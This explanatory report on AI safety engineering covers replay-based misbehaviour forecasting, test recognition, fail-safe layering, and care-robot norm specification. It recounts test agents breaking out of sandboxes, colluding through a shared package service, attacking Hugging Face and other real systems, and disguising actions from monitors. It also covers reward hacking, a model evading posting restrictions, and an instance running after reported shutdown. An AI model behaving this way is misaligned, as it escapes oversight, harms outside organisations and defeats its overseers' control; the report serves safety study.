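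They then forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They finalised the forecasts before looking at the real figures, although they had updated their software after the model's release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast across the GPT-5 models was off by a factor of 1.5. For large changes, the method correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before.

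Overall, replay predicted how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave about as well as simply assuming that its rates would match its predecessor's. Replay was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours but no better on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance. Many rates had barely changed, and replay adds errors of its own. Replay helps a developer most when a new model differs a lot from the old one, but nobody knows beforehand whether it will.

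The largest error was for calculator hacking itself. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high, so even a known behaviour can be hard to measure. Williams and colleagues were somewhat surprised that their worst errors came more from differences between the replay software and the real product than from changes in what users asked. They calculated that with a perfect copy of the product, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging, because a company can improve its software more easily than it can predict its users.

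Replay is harder for agents, because an untested model could damage live systems by running real commands. OpenAI instead had another model simulate the tools' responses. At first, a model comparing real and simulated sessions mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6 percent of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator a copy of the code, records of past tool responses and other aids, the rate rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

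The method also misses rare failures. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A disaster that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Outsiders also can't see OpenAI's conversations. When Williams and colleagues instead used WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold, which is still accurate enough to be useful to an independent auditor.

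### Staged release as a test

A *staged release* gives a system to a few users first and expands access only if nothing serious goes wrong. It tests the system in real use while limiting how many people a failure can harm. With few users, it can also miss rare failures. If 100 employees each run 20 sessions a day for 15 working days without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 1 in 10,000 sessions. If sessions lasted days, the same period would include far fewer of them.

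OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a staged release that uncovered serious problems. OpenAI gave some employees access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model then showed several kinds of unwanted behaviour that existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access.

One failed assumption was that a model would stop when it met a restriction and go back to the user, as earlier models had done. In a test on a public contest to train a small language model quickly, OpenAI told the new model to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions were to post them publicly on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions and got past the restrictions on outside access after an hour of trying, so a short test would have missed this behaviour.

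OpenAI had also assumed that it could keep a model within bounds by checking its actions one at a time. In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. Each step could look acceptable, but together the steps led to something nobody would have approved.

OpenAI made four changes before it restored limited access:

- It built new tests from the incidents.
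- It trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it and alert the user.
- It made it easier for users to see what the model had done.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, the model explored other computers on the company's network without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to reach some belonging to other employees. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access.

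This is good evidence that the changes help with the problems OpenAI had already seen, but weaker evidence about new ones, since the company chose the replayed cases from past incidents and gave no counts. The blogger thezvi praised OpenAI for pausing access and publishing the details, but doubted that it had fixed the underlying problem, that the model would break its instructions to finish a task. That criticism seems fair. Better memory may help with instructions a model loses track of, but in the case of the private solutions, the model told the user it was working around a check.

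The contest also shows that a small release can have effects that nobody can undo. OpenAI quickly closed the public posting, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cited it. The leaked technique was helpful and did little harm. If customers' data had leaked instead, limiting access to a few employees would not have protected anyone.

Developers can keep looking for unpredicted behaviour after a wider release. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, used reasoning models to search users' responses for signs of unknown misbehaviour. Developers can investigate what led to an annoyed reply, even if nobody had predicted the behaviour. This works less well for something like calculator hacking, where the user may get a plausible answer and have no reason to complain.

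### When a model recognises the test

All of these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. That may be false if the model can tell the two apart, because it could then behave well only when tested.

Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete sessions and asked whether each was a test or real use. It classified between 98.9 and 100 percent of sessions from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones. The similar rates for real and replayed conversations are a strong point in favour of replay. The model seemed to rely mainly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

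A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about whether it is being tested when nobody asks. So the researchers also looked for *metagaming*, meaning reasoning about how people will grade or oversee the model's work. They found it in 62 percent of sessions from one group of alignment tests and 76 percent from another, but in 0.12 percent of real conversations.

It is harder to establish whether this changes what models do. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) states that awareness of being in a test has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Anthropic tried to measure the effect in Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing the internal activity associated with recognising a test. The model then became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, with little change on other tests, according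 to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

Anthropic offered two explanations. The model may behave worse when it doesn't identify a request as a possible test, in which case the ordinary results were too favourable. Or it may detect misuse partly by checking whether a request looks like a test. It would then run the same check on a real criminal's request, so the experiment would have disabled a useful defence. thezvi thought it should not be hard to find out which explanation is right.

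Testers can also make their tests more realistic. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote its scenarios and added a classifier that makes the auditor redo implausible messages. Together, these changes reduced Claude models' stated awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3 percent. But several models also took fewer surprising actions on their own initiative, apparently because the more realistic scenarios hid the opportunities for such actions too well for the models to notice them. A tester who looked only at this drop in surprising actions could wrongly conclude that the models were safer.

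Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri's auditor real system instructions, tool definitions and code. The share of comparisons in which a Petri session passed as the real one rose from 4.6 to 32.8 percent, where 50 percent would mean that nobody could tell them apart. The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. The less realistic tests therefore do not seem to have been very misleading about that behaviour, though even the more realistic sessions were fairly easy to spot.

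A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting mentions can miss some cases. Anthropic looked for such cases in the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview. The summary *Section 4a* reports that in about 29 percent of audit transcripts, the model privately considered that it might be in a test.

The difficulty is greatest for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI built a test inspired by the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model given a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 48 percent of cases, and Astra did so in none. Under the rule of three, finding no such behaviour in 100 independent cases would still be consistent with a true rate of up to 3 percent. That limit would also apply only if Astra behaved the same way outside the test.

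Transformer reported that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being in a test much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access, concluded that because of this, low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a note that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

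OpenAI also assessed Astra in a simulation of work inside the company. Sify reports that the simulation covered more than 54,000 coding tasks, and that Astra produced roughly half as many higher-severity warnings of misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is probably more informative than the result of zero, because tasks modelled on real work should be harder to recognise as a test. However, the 5 percent recognition rate for replayed conversations came from GPT-5.2, and Astra may be better at distinguishing tests from real use.

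## Designing hazards out and adding fail-safes

If a model can recognise a test, its makers cannot be sure from a good result how it will behave in use. They have to decide how much the system's safety should depend on the model behaving well and how much on the barriers around it. IEEE's safety committee proposed a rule for this decision in 2016.

### Safe by design

IEEE recommended that potentially dangerous systems be "safe by design", meaning that the safety precautions should prove unnecessary if everything goes to plan. It still recommended precautions, including boxes (sealed environments that cut a system off from the outside world), tripwires (checks that detect a forbidden action), monitors and limits on what the system can do. But it wanted teams to treat these as *fail-safes*, which limit harm if the design fails, and not as the first line of defence.

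The committee's example is a system that has a strong incentive to manipulate its operators but can't, because its designers have restricted its actions. This system is not safe by design, since its safety depends on the designers having thought of every way it could manipulate someone. Suppose a company rewards a customer-service model for high ratings and stops it from offering refunds for them. The model still gains from anything else that raises ratings, such as falsely promising a repair tomorrow. If the company instead rewards the model for problems that are still solved a month later, the model gains nothing from the false promise.

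The committee cited buffer overflows in C as part of its case against adding safety afterwards. Later tools for C added a fail-safe by placing guard values next to sensitive memory, so that a program can detect some overflows and stop. Removing the cause of the overflows would mean rewriting a vast amount of software.

The committee also wanted teams to choose a method at the start that leads to systems they can align with their intentions, since changing methods late in a project may be difficult. Natural selection produced brains by *hill climbing*, which means keeping small changes that help. Brains are hard to understand, and the committee thought it would be very hard to rework one until people could trust it with unchecked power. It expected AI built by pure trial and error to have the same problem. Developers of large language models have mostly chosen gradient descent, a form of hill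 climbing, so they face the difficulty the committee described.

### Four engineering strategies

Engineers worked through similar choices long before language models. *Principles of Engineering Safety* (Niklas Möller and Sven Ove Hansson, 2008) describes four safety strategies, and *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Kush Varshney, 2016) applies them to machine learning.

| Strategy | In ordinary engineering | In machine learning |
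|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | Fill an airship with helium, which can't burn, instead of hydrogen. | Use models that people can interpret, and leave out inputs that have no causal link to the outcome. |
| Safety reserves | Build a beam to hold several times its expected load. | Allow for conditions of use that differ from training, and for groups the model serves badly. |
| Safe failure | Fit a train with a handle that applies the brakes when the driver lets go. | Let the model decline to answer when it is unsure, and pass the case to a person. |
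| Procedural safeguards | Train staff, post warnings and carry out audits. | Open the data and code to inspection, and design the product so that non-experts don't misuse it. |

These strategies can help even when nobody knows how likely a failure is, so they are useful against unanticipated behaviour. For example, helium doesn't burn, so a spark can't ignite the gas in a helium airship, even if the spark comes from a source the designers never considered.

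A developer can apply inherently safe design to a coding model by deleting the finished fix from a project's history before training, so there is no need to stop the model from copying it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which describes the company's response to an attack by its own agents, gives examples of the other three approaches. As a safety reserve, OpenAI requires monitoring whenever its Astra-class models use tools, because they *may* have critical hacking abilities. For safe failure, it rewards models in training for stopping or asking for help when a task is broken. One of its procedural safeguards is that, after the most severe alarms, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

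Only inherently safe design fully meets IEEE's rule. The safe-failure strategy also has a weakness in machine learning, because a model that gives a wrong answer with high confidence won't pass the case to a person.

### A standard for fail-safes

IEEE approved a project to develop a standard for fail-safes in June 2017 and published the result, IEEE 7009-2024, on 5 July 2024. It lists the standard as active (IEEE, 2024). According to its abstract, the standard provides developers, users and regulators with a baseline of methods and tools for developing, implementing and using fail-safe mechanisms in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. In *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, Wallace introduces the evidence behind the standard and explains that its developers drew partly on published literature, which they have released as a public evidence base.

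StandICT.eu's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, an entry in a European catalogue of standards, describes procedures for measuring, testing and certifying how safely a system fails, on a scale from weak to strong. IEEE's own abstract mentions neither certification nor a scale, so a buyer should check the published standard before asking a supplier for a grade.

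### What several layers buy

Teams often combine fail-safes so that one catches what another misses. Suppose a system has three fail-safes, and each misses 1 dangerous action in 10. If their misses are independent, all three miss a given dangerous action with probability 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's misses have a common cause that defeats all three at once, such as a log they all read that omits some actions. The common cause then lets through 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of all dangerous actions. Each safeguard misses another 0.09 independently, so the joint miss rate is about 0.01 + 0.09³ = 0.0107, or 1 in 93.

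| Share of misses with a common cause | Three safeguards miss | Four safeguards miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 percent | about 1 in 510 | about 1 in 910 |
| 10 percent | about 1 in 93 | about 1 in 99 |

With a 10 percent overlap, adding a fourth safeguard barely helps, while reducing the overlap to 1 percent makes the original three more than five times as effective. A team that can afford only one improvement should therefore find out what its safeguards have in common before buying another.

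The calculation also treats a dangerous action as a single event, but an agent can try again, and other agents can try too. If 1,200 agents each make one independent attempt, and each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past all three independent safeguards, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70 percent. If the agents can communicate, one that succeeds can tell the rest what worked.

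### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, without being told to. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether models can exploit software weaknesses. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that its customers' models have, which left containment as the first line of defence.

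OpenAI assumed that the agents could not reach the internet or communicate with one another. These two barriers looked separate, but they could fail together because both depended on one internal service, which supplied the agents with software packages. The agents used this service to leave each other messages and, through previously unknown flaws, to get online.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. The figures are therefore approximate.

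The agents were trying to pass the test. No model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, according to OpenAI, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed. Many agents had worked out the required answer but believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found it. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how agents found their answers, so the attack did not help them.

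This closely resembles IEEE's example of a system held back only by its restrictions. OpenAI found that training had rewarded the research model for probing its surroundings when the expected tools didn't work. The unsolved tasks then gave it a reason to probe again. IEEE's 2016 draft also repeated a warning that capable systems may seek resources as a step towards almost any goal. Some agents did begin collecting passwords and gaining access that might help the group, even when these were no use for their own tasks.

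OpenAI also had warnings. One of its teams saw the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call traced it to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. After the package service failed on 4 July, the security team closed the routes it knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised these missed chances. OpenAI finally detected the activity on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face a day later.

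The early July repair was what Yudkowsky would call ordinary paranoia, because it blocked known routes but left in place the service they used. OpenAI has since removed that service from the environments where its research agents run.

Other safeguards were missing altogether. In later tests, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses in its products could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times less likely. It also calculated that its current monitor, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring with the incident in mind, so the monitor it had in June might have done worse.

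The models' own restraint was also a layer of protection, but an unreliable one. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and left. One hesitated because nobody had authorised it to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then carried on when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Such a message can weaken the restraint of many agents at once, so it is another common cause of failure.

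CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported that OpenAI concluded alignment had failed as much as security, and the company changed both. It now requires high-risk code to run in isolated virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls. It also requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and evaluations where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. To improve alignment, OpenAI is training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unverified agents. It paused some training while it made these changes.

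The alignment training comes closest to following IEEE's rule, because it aims to remove the reason for an attack. Removing every unsolvable task would do this more directly, but OpenAI says the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that every problem has a legitimate solution.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations.

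The models were supposed to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Their instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the environment, had left it connected. Neither company had checked every connection beforehand or monitored the runs closely enough to notice.

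One false assumption therefore disabled two safeguards. It left the connection open and, because Anthropic repeated it in the instructions, gave the models reason to think nothing they attacked was real.

The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs but continued anyway. It reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data.
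- Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. It published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems.
- An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, though it had already broken in.

Anthropic noted that the newest model behaved best but warned against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. The failures were also rare. At a rate of six in 141,006, a trial of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4 percent chance of including one.

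The office of US Representative Casar objected in a letter that the earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about three months. It added that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested that the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's public disclosure, and the two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything either.

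In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. It later judged them more harshly, acknowledging that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The later view seems better supported, since Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a misconfigured connection can't explain that case.

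Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. Before resuming them, it announced changes to its models, containment, monitoring and rules for outside testers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. It also temporarily moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. Its pre-release checks now include a deliberately misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution, which tests whether a model will stop. Anthropic thought listing in the instructions which systems the model may attack, a much simpler fix, would probably have prevented the incidents.

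### IEEE's five technical goals in 2026

In 2016, IEEE set AI teams five technical goals. The events of 2026 give some idea of how far developers have got with each:

- *Research on known safety problems.* Companies do a lot of this, but reward hacking persists. Anthropic says that reducing it becomes harder as models advance.
- *Transparent reasoning.* Monitors can read what a model writes as it reasons, and OpenAI's agents wrote openly about cheating. But Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI replied, in effect, that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors read.
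- *Secure test environments.* Models at both companies reached outside systems, in one case through unknown flaws and in the other through a connection that someone had left open.
- *Graceful failure.* OpenAI's agents rarely gave up on impossible tasks. The company is now training them to stop, but its August reports don't show how well this works.
- *Acceptance of shutdown (corrigibility).* OpenAI could stop its research model, but not all at once. Six days after staff reported that every version was off, they found another one running. It is also hard to test whether a model would resist shutdown, because it may recognise the test.

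IEEE wanted teams to understand how and why a system works well enough to ensure that it avoids the known kinds of failure. This is a more ambitious aim for transparency than reading a model's notes, and nobody can achieve it for a large language model.

### When nobody can verify the design

That gap is the basis of an objection to IEEE's rule. A system is safe by design if it is safe when everything goes to plan, but the plan depends on the model having the aims its trainers intended, which they can't check. IEEE acknowledged in another chapter of the 2016 draft that developers would probably be unable, for the foreseeable future, to guarantee that a system always behaves as intended. On this view, a team should assume that its model may work against it, and build safeguards that hold even then. Researchers call this approach *AI control*. Its practical advantage is that engineers can test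 a safeguard by attacking it.

The objection is right about what a team can rely on today. A team that cannot verify a model's aims needs fail-safes wherever the model runs, including in internal tests. IEEE's phrase "first line of defense" could mislead a team into thinking fail-safes matter less than they do.

Better design is still worth pursuing even though a model's aims are hard to verify. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before the July breach, and the agents still found a way out. A more capable model may find flaws that this year's testers can't. A team can also remove many bad incentives without knowing a model's aims. For example, it can take unsolvable tasks out of a test or stop rewarding answers that a model got by tampering. Both changes make an attack less likely whatever the model's aims are.

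### Whether safety measures only postpone failure

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, raise a stranger objection, which is that safety measures may make matters worse by postponing failure until AI is more powerful. They compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk. The chalk would improve her grip, but it wouldn't prevent the fall, so she would only fall from higher up. Their argument has four premises:

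1. A safety failure will occur. One definition they offer is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

If all four premises are true, people should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and invite anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant to say which premise is false.

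A simple calculation shows how the conclusion could follow. Suppose AI has the same chance p of failing each year until it fails. A failure in the first year does 1 unit of harm, and the harm grows by half every year after that. The expected harm of the first failure is

p + 1.5p(1 − p) + 1.5²p(1 − p)² + … = p / (1 − 1.5(1 − p)),

provided that p is more than one third. If p is 50 percent, the expected harm is 2 units. If a safety measure reduces p to 40 percent, the expected harm doubles to 4.

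But if the danger ends after three years, because developers stop making their systems more powerful or find a lasting solution, failure is no longer certain. Lowering p then reduces the expected harm, from 1.16 units at 50 percent to 1.08 at 40 percent and 0.42 at 10 percent, so safety measures help. The argument therefore depends heavily on its first premise.

Optimists reject the first premise and expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues discuss three replies. The first is that safety depends on fallible people and equipment. The second is that preventing every disaster takes much finer control than causing one. The third is that even if an AI's powers to protect and to harm were evenly matched, random fluctuations would eventually favour harm. These replies make perfect safety look unattainable, but they don't show that a disaster is certain within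 any particular period.

People who favour mitigation reject the second premise, because they expect to limit the damage when AI fails. The paper answers that mitigation has the same weak points as prevention, and that undoing damage is harder still. But it concedes that some measures both prevent failures and limit their damage. Handles fixed to the cliff would make a climber less likely to fall and also give them something to grab if they did. This seems the most useful reply for engineers. An access permission that expires after each task is like a handle, because it limits what a failing agent can reach. A test that mainly reassures managers enough to approve a more powerful model is more like chalk. OpenAI's new monitoring is partly like each, because it can catch an attack and also allows the company to resume research.

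The paper's third reply, which it calls holism, is that people should look beyond the first failure to everything that follows, including what they learn from it. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every later climb worse too.

The incidents of 2026 offer some evidence about whether companies learn from small failures. They fall far short of the paper's definition of failure, yet one company's disclosure led another to search its own records within two days. One of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the Hugging Face attack was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". But OpenAI had smaller warnings in May and June and continued its tests. A company can learn from a small failure only if somebody notices it and recognises what it means. That requires monitoring, which is itself a safety measure.

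## Finding, building in and checking social and moral norms

A care robot in a nursing home could have no bad incentives, no internet access and a working stop button, and the residents could still have good reason to dislike it. It might enter bedrooms without knocking, or tell a resident's daughter about a fall the resident wanted to keep private. The robot would be working as designed but breaking *norms*, a community's expectations about how one should or should not act in a certain context.

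A separate committee of the IEEE initiative worked on this problem. In both the 2016 draft and the First Edition of *Ethically Aligned Design*, it advised designers to identify the norms of the community the system will enter, build those norms into the system, and check whether the system follows them. The committee expected designers to repeat these steps, because they would miss some norms at first and others would change.

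### Identifying the norms of a nursing home

A *value* is something people hold to be worth protecting, such as privacy or fairness. The IEEE committee started from norms because researchers still disagree about what values are, and nobody can point to the part of a program that corresponds to "fairness". Norms are easier to work with because people can observe them in behaviour and engineers can write them as instructions, such as "knock before entering a resident's bedroom". The committee argued that a community's whole network of norms is likely to reflect its values, so a robot that follows the norms would reflect the values too.

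That last step is the weakest. Staff in a short-handed care home may have stopped knocking on residents' doors because they have 40 people to wash before breakfast. Someone who recorded this would learn about the staffing, but not much about how people there value privacy. Designers therefore need to ask why people follow a practice as well as how often they follow it.

The committee considered a universal set of norms unrealistic because norms differ between communities, from families to whole nations. They also depend on the task. A robot that helps people bathe needs different norms from a self-driving car, even in the same household.

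Laws are fairly easy to find because they are written down. For unwritten norms, IEEE recommended research that combines several disciplines and methods. Researchers can observe what people do and interview them about what they expect of one another. The committee also pointed to a study of a large financial firm that used surveys and coordination games. In a typical coordination game, each player rates how appropriate an action is and earns money if the rating matches the group's most common answer. A carer who privately thinks knocking is a waste of time would still rate walking in without knocking as inappropriate if she expected her colleagues to do so. The game reveals this shared expectation, which a survey of private opinions might miss.

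Survey respondents also need to have the right situation in mind. The committee cited a poll by the Open Roboethics initiative on whether a care robot should bring an alcoholic a drink. According to the poll's headline, the answer depended on who owned the robot. A robot in a nursing home usually belongs to the home, so a survey of people who were imagining a robot of their own could mislead designers.

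### Unjust practices and outvoted residents

Research can show what a community expects, but not whether the expectation is just. Suppose care home staff habitually talk about residents with dementia in front of them, as if they weren't there. The residents may have stopped objecting. A robot that learned this habit would follow it more consistently than any carer.

The committee answered that universal human rights must limit which norms designers may build in, although rights are too general to supply all the norms a robot needs. A user's wishes are also subject to the wider community's norms, so a robot should refuse a racist user's demand to insult certain groups. If the community itself has racist or sexist practices, designers may sometimes have to persuade it to accept a system that follows international law or broader humanitarian principles instead. IEEE acknowledged that settling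 such disputes might require new democratic processes, but did not describe them in its chapter.

Rights are most useful against clear wrongs, such as locking residents in their rooms for convenience. They are less useful when two reasonable claims conflict. If the home proposes a camera in the dining room, one resident may object for privacy reasons while another wants staff to notice quickly if she chokes.

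In its 2016 draft, IEEE advised designers to give priority to the values shared by "the larger stakeholder groups", even over the views of the manufacturer or the client. This stops a manufacturer from imposing its own preferences, but without other safeguards it also lets a majority of residents override the rest. The same chapter called for special attention to vulnerable and under-represented people. Its definition of "vulnerable" includes people who become vulnerable only because of the system, such as factory workers beside a 400-pound robot, so it also covers anyone whom a care robot lifts out of bed.

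The First Edition dropped the advice that designers favour larger groups. It recommended research into how people weigh competing norms, and required the norms to represent vulnerable and under-represented groups as well as the dominant one.

Some conflicts between a majority and a minority don't need a vote. Suppose 36 of a home's 40 residents are happy for the robot to knock once and come in, while four want it to wait for an answer. The robot can store a different setting for each room. But the camera in the dining room is either on or off for everyone there, so the residents have to share one setting. Designers can avoid a lot of argument by first working out which norms can vary from person to person and which everyone has to share.

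The committee wanted members of the affected groups to take part in work on shared norms, from planning to testing. This is hard in a nursing home because some residents can't answer a survey. Their relatives can answer for them, but a worried son may want more monitoring than his father would have accepted.

### Turning a norm into an instruction

People usually express norms as obligations and prohibitions, which engineers can represent in a program. But to represent a norm such as "do not stand too close", engineers also have to choose a minimum distance, and that choice involves a moral judgement.

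Suppose designers have a robot approach each of the 40 residents, and each resident says "stop" when they begin to feel uncomfortable. The stopping distances average 0.9 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and are roughly normally distributed. If the robot always stays 0.9 metres away, it will be too close for about 20 residents. To reduce that number to two, or 5 percent, it has to stay 0.9 + 1.645 × 0.3 ≈ 1.4 metres away. At that distance, a resident with poor hearing may not understand the robot, and it can't help anyone out of a chair.

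So the robot needs a different distance for each task, and the designers have to decide how much discomfort is acceptable and for whom. If they write only "1.4" in the code, nobody will later know they made that decision. IEEE wanted inspectors to be able to trace each norm from the original research to the finished system, including how the designers resolved any conflicts.

The First Edition described two basic ways to build in norms. Engineers can write explicit rules for a program to apply, but the program can't learn or adapt. They can also train a system on examples of acceptable behaviour, but then they have little control over what it learns. IEEE did not choose between these approaches, and it also described hybrids in which a trained component proposes an action and a rule-based "gateway" checks it before the robot acts.

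The gateway can also serve as a fail-safe. Designers would give it a few strict rules that the robot must never break, and the gateway would disable or restrict the robot if it broke one. The committee advised against letting the gateway adjust its own settings while running.

### A rule with exceptions

SLEEC is a language for writing explicit norms, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns it covers. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes how to turn a broad principle into a rule. Ethicists, lawyers, engineers, users and others first choose a principle, such as respect for autonomy. They then look for a *proxy*, something a robot can detect or do that stands in for the principle, such as asking for a resident's assent. Finally, they write a rule that uses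 the proxy.

If the robot lacks an ability that a rule requires, the team has to add the ability or revise the rule. If no combination of abilities and rules works, Calinescu and colleagues want the team to cancel the robot, and they consider this a good outcome. A proxy can also mislead, as an objective function can. For example, a resident with dementia may say "yes" to a question she has not understood.

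*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) gives an example for a healthcare robot that opens curtains. In simplified notation, the rule is:

```
when CurtainRequest then OpenCurtains
    unless undressed then KeepClosed and Explain
        unless highlyDistressed then OpenCurtains
```

Each "unless" introduces an exception, which SLEEC researchers call a *defeater*. When both exceptions apply, the last one decides what the robot does.

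| Resident is undressed | Resident is highly distressed | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Opens the curtains |
| Yes | No | Keeps them closed and explains why |
| No | Yes | Opens the curtains |
| Yes | Yes | Opens the curtains |

Earlier work treated "unless" as a logical "or", which *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* criticises for creating inconsistencies in rules with several exceptions. The order of the clauses matters, as the curtain rule shows. If the rule meant only "the robot opens the curtains, or the resident is undressed, or she is distressed", an undressed resident would make the whole statement true whatever the robot did, so the rule would not determine what the robot should do.

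The last row of the table is debatable, because it puts relieving distress above privacy. A resident might be ashamed to learn that visitors had seen her from the car park, and it could be better for the robot to fetch a carer. But at least a relative or an ethicist can see the choice in the rule and object to it. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) reports that people without technical training, including lawyers and regulators, have been able to use the language.

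### Detecting a conflict

Two sensible rules can make it impossible for a robot to obey both. Calinescu and colleagues found an example in the rules for ALMI, a robot that helps people with mild impairments at home. With the names changed to suit a nursing home, the rules are:

```
Fire: when SmokeAlarm then CallHelp within 2 minutes

Fall: when ResidentOnFloor then CallHelp within 4 minutes
    unless (not residentAgrees) then not CallHelp within 4 minutes
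```

The exception in the fall rule is meant to respect the wishes of a resident who doesn't want any fuss. Suppose a resident falls at minute 0 and refuses help, so the robot must not call before minute 4. If a smoke alarm goes off at minute 1, the fire rule requires a call by minute 3, and the robot cannot follow both rules.

More generally, suppose the alarm sounds *s* minutes after the fall and the ban on calling lasts *b* minutes. The robot must call by minute *s* + 2 but can't call before minute *b*, so it can't obey both rules when *s* + 2 < *b*. With a four-minute ban, this happens if the alarm sounds less than two minutes after the fall.

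A person could find this conflict by drawing a timeline, but with dozens of rules the work soon becomes unmanageable. Feng and colleagues built a tool that translates the rules into logic and asks a solver whether any sequence of events could satisfy all of them. If the solver proves that none can, the tool uses the proof to identify the rules responsible. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) lists five problems that the tool can look for:

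- *Vacuous conflict.* A rule causes a contradiction every time it applies.
- *Situational conflict.* Rules contradict each other only in some circumstances, such as a fire soon after a fall.
- *Insufficiency.* The rules fail to prevent something that people have said must not happen.
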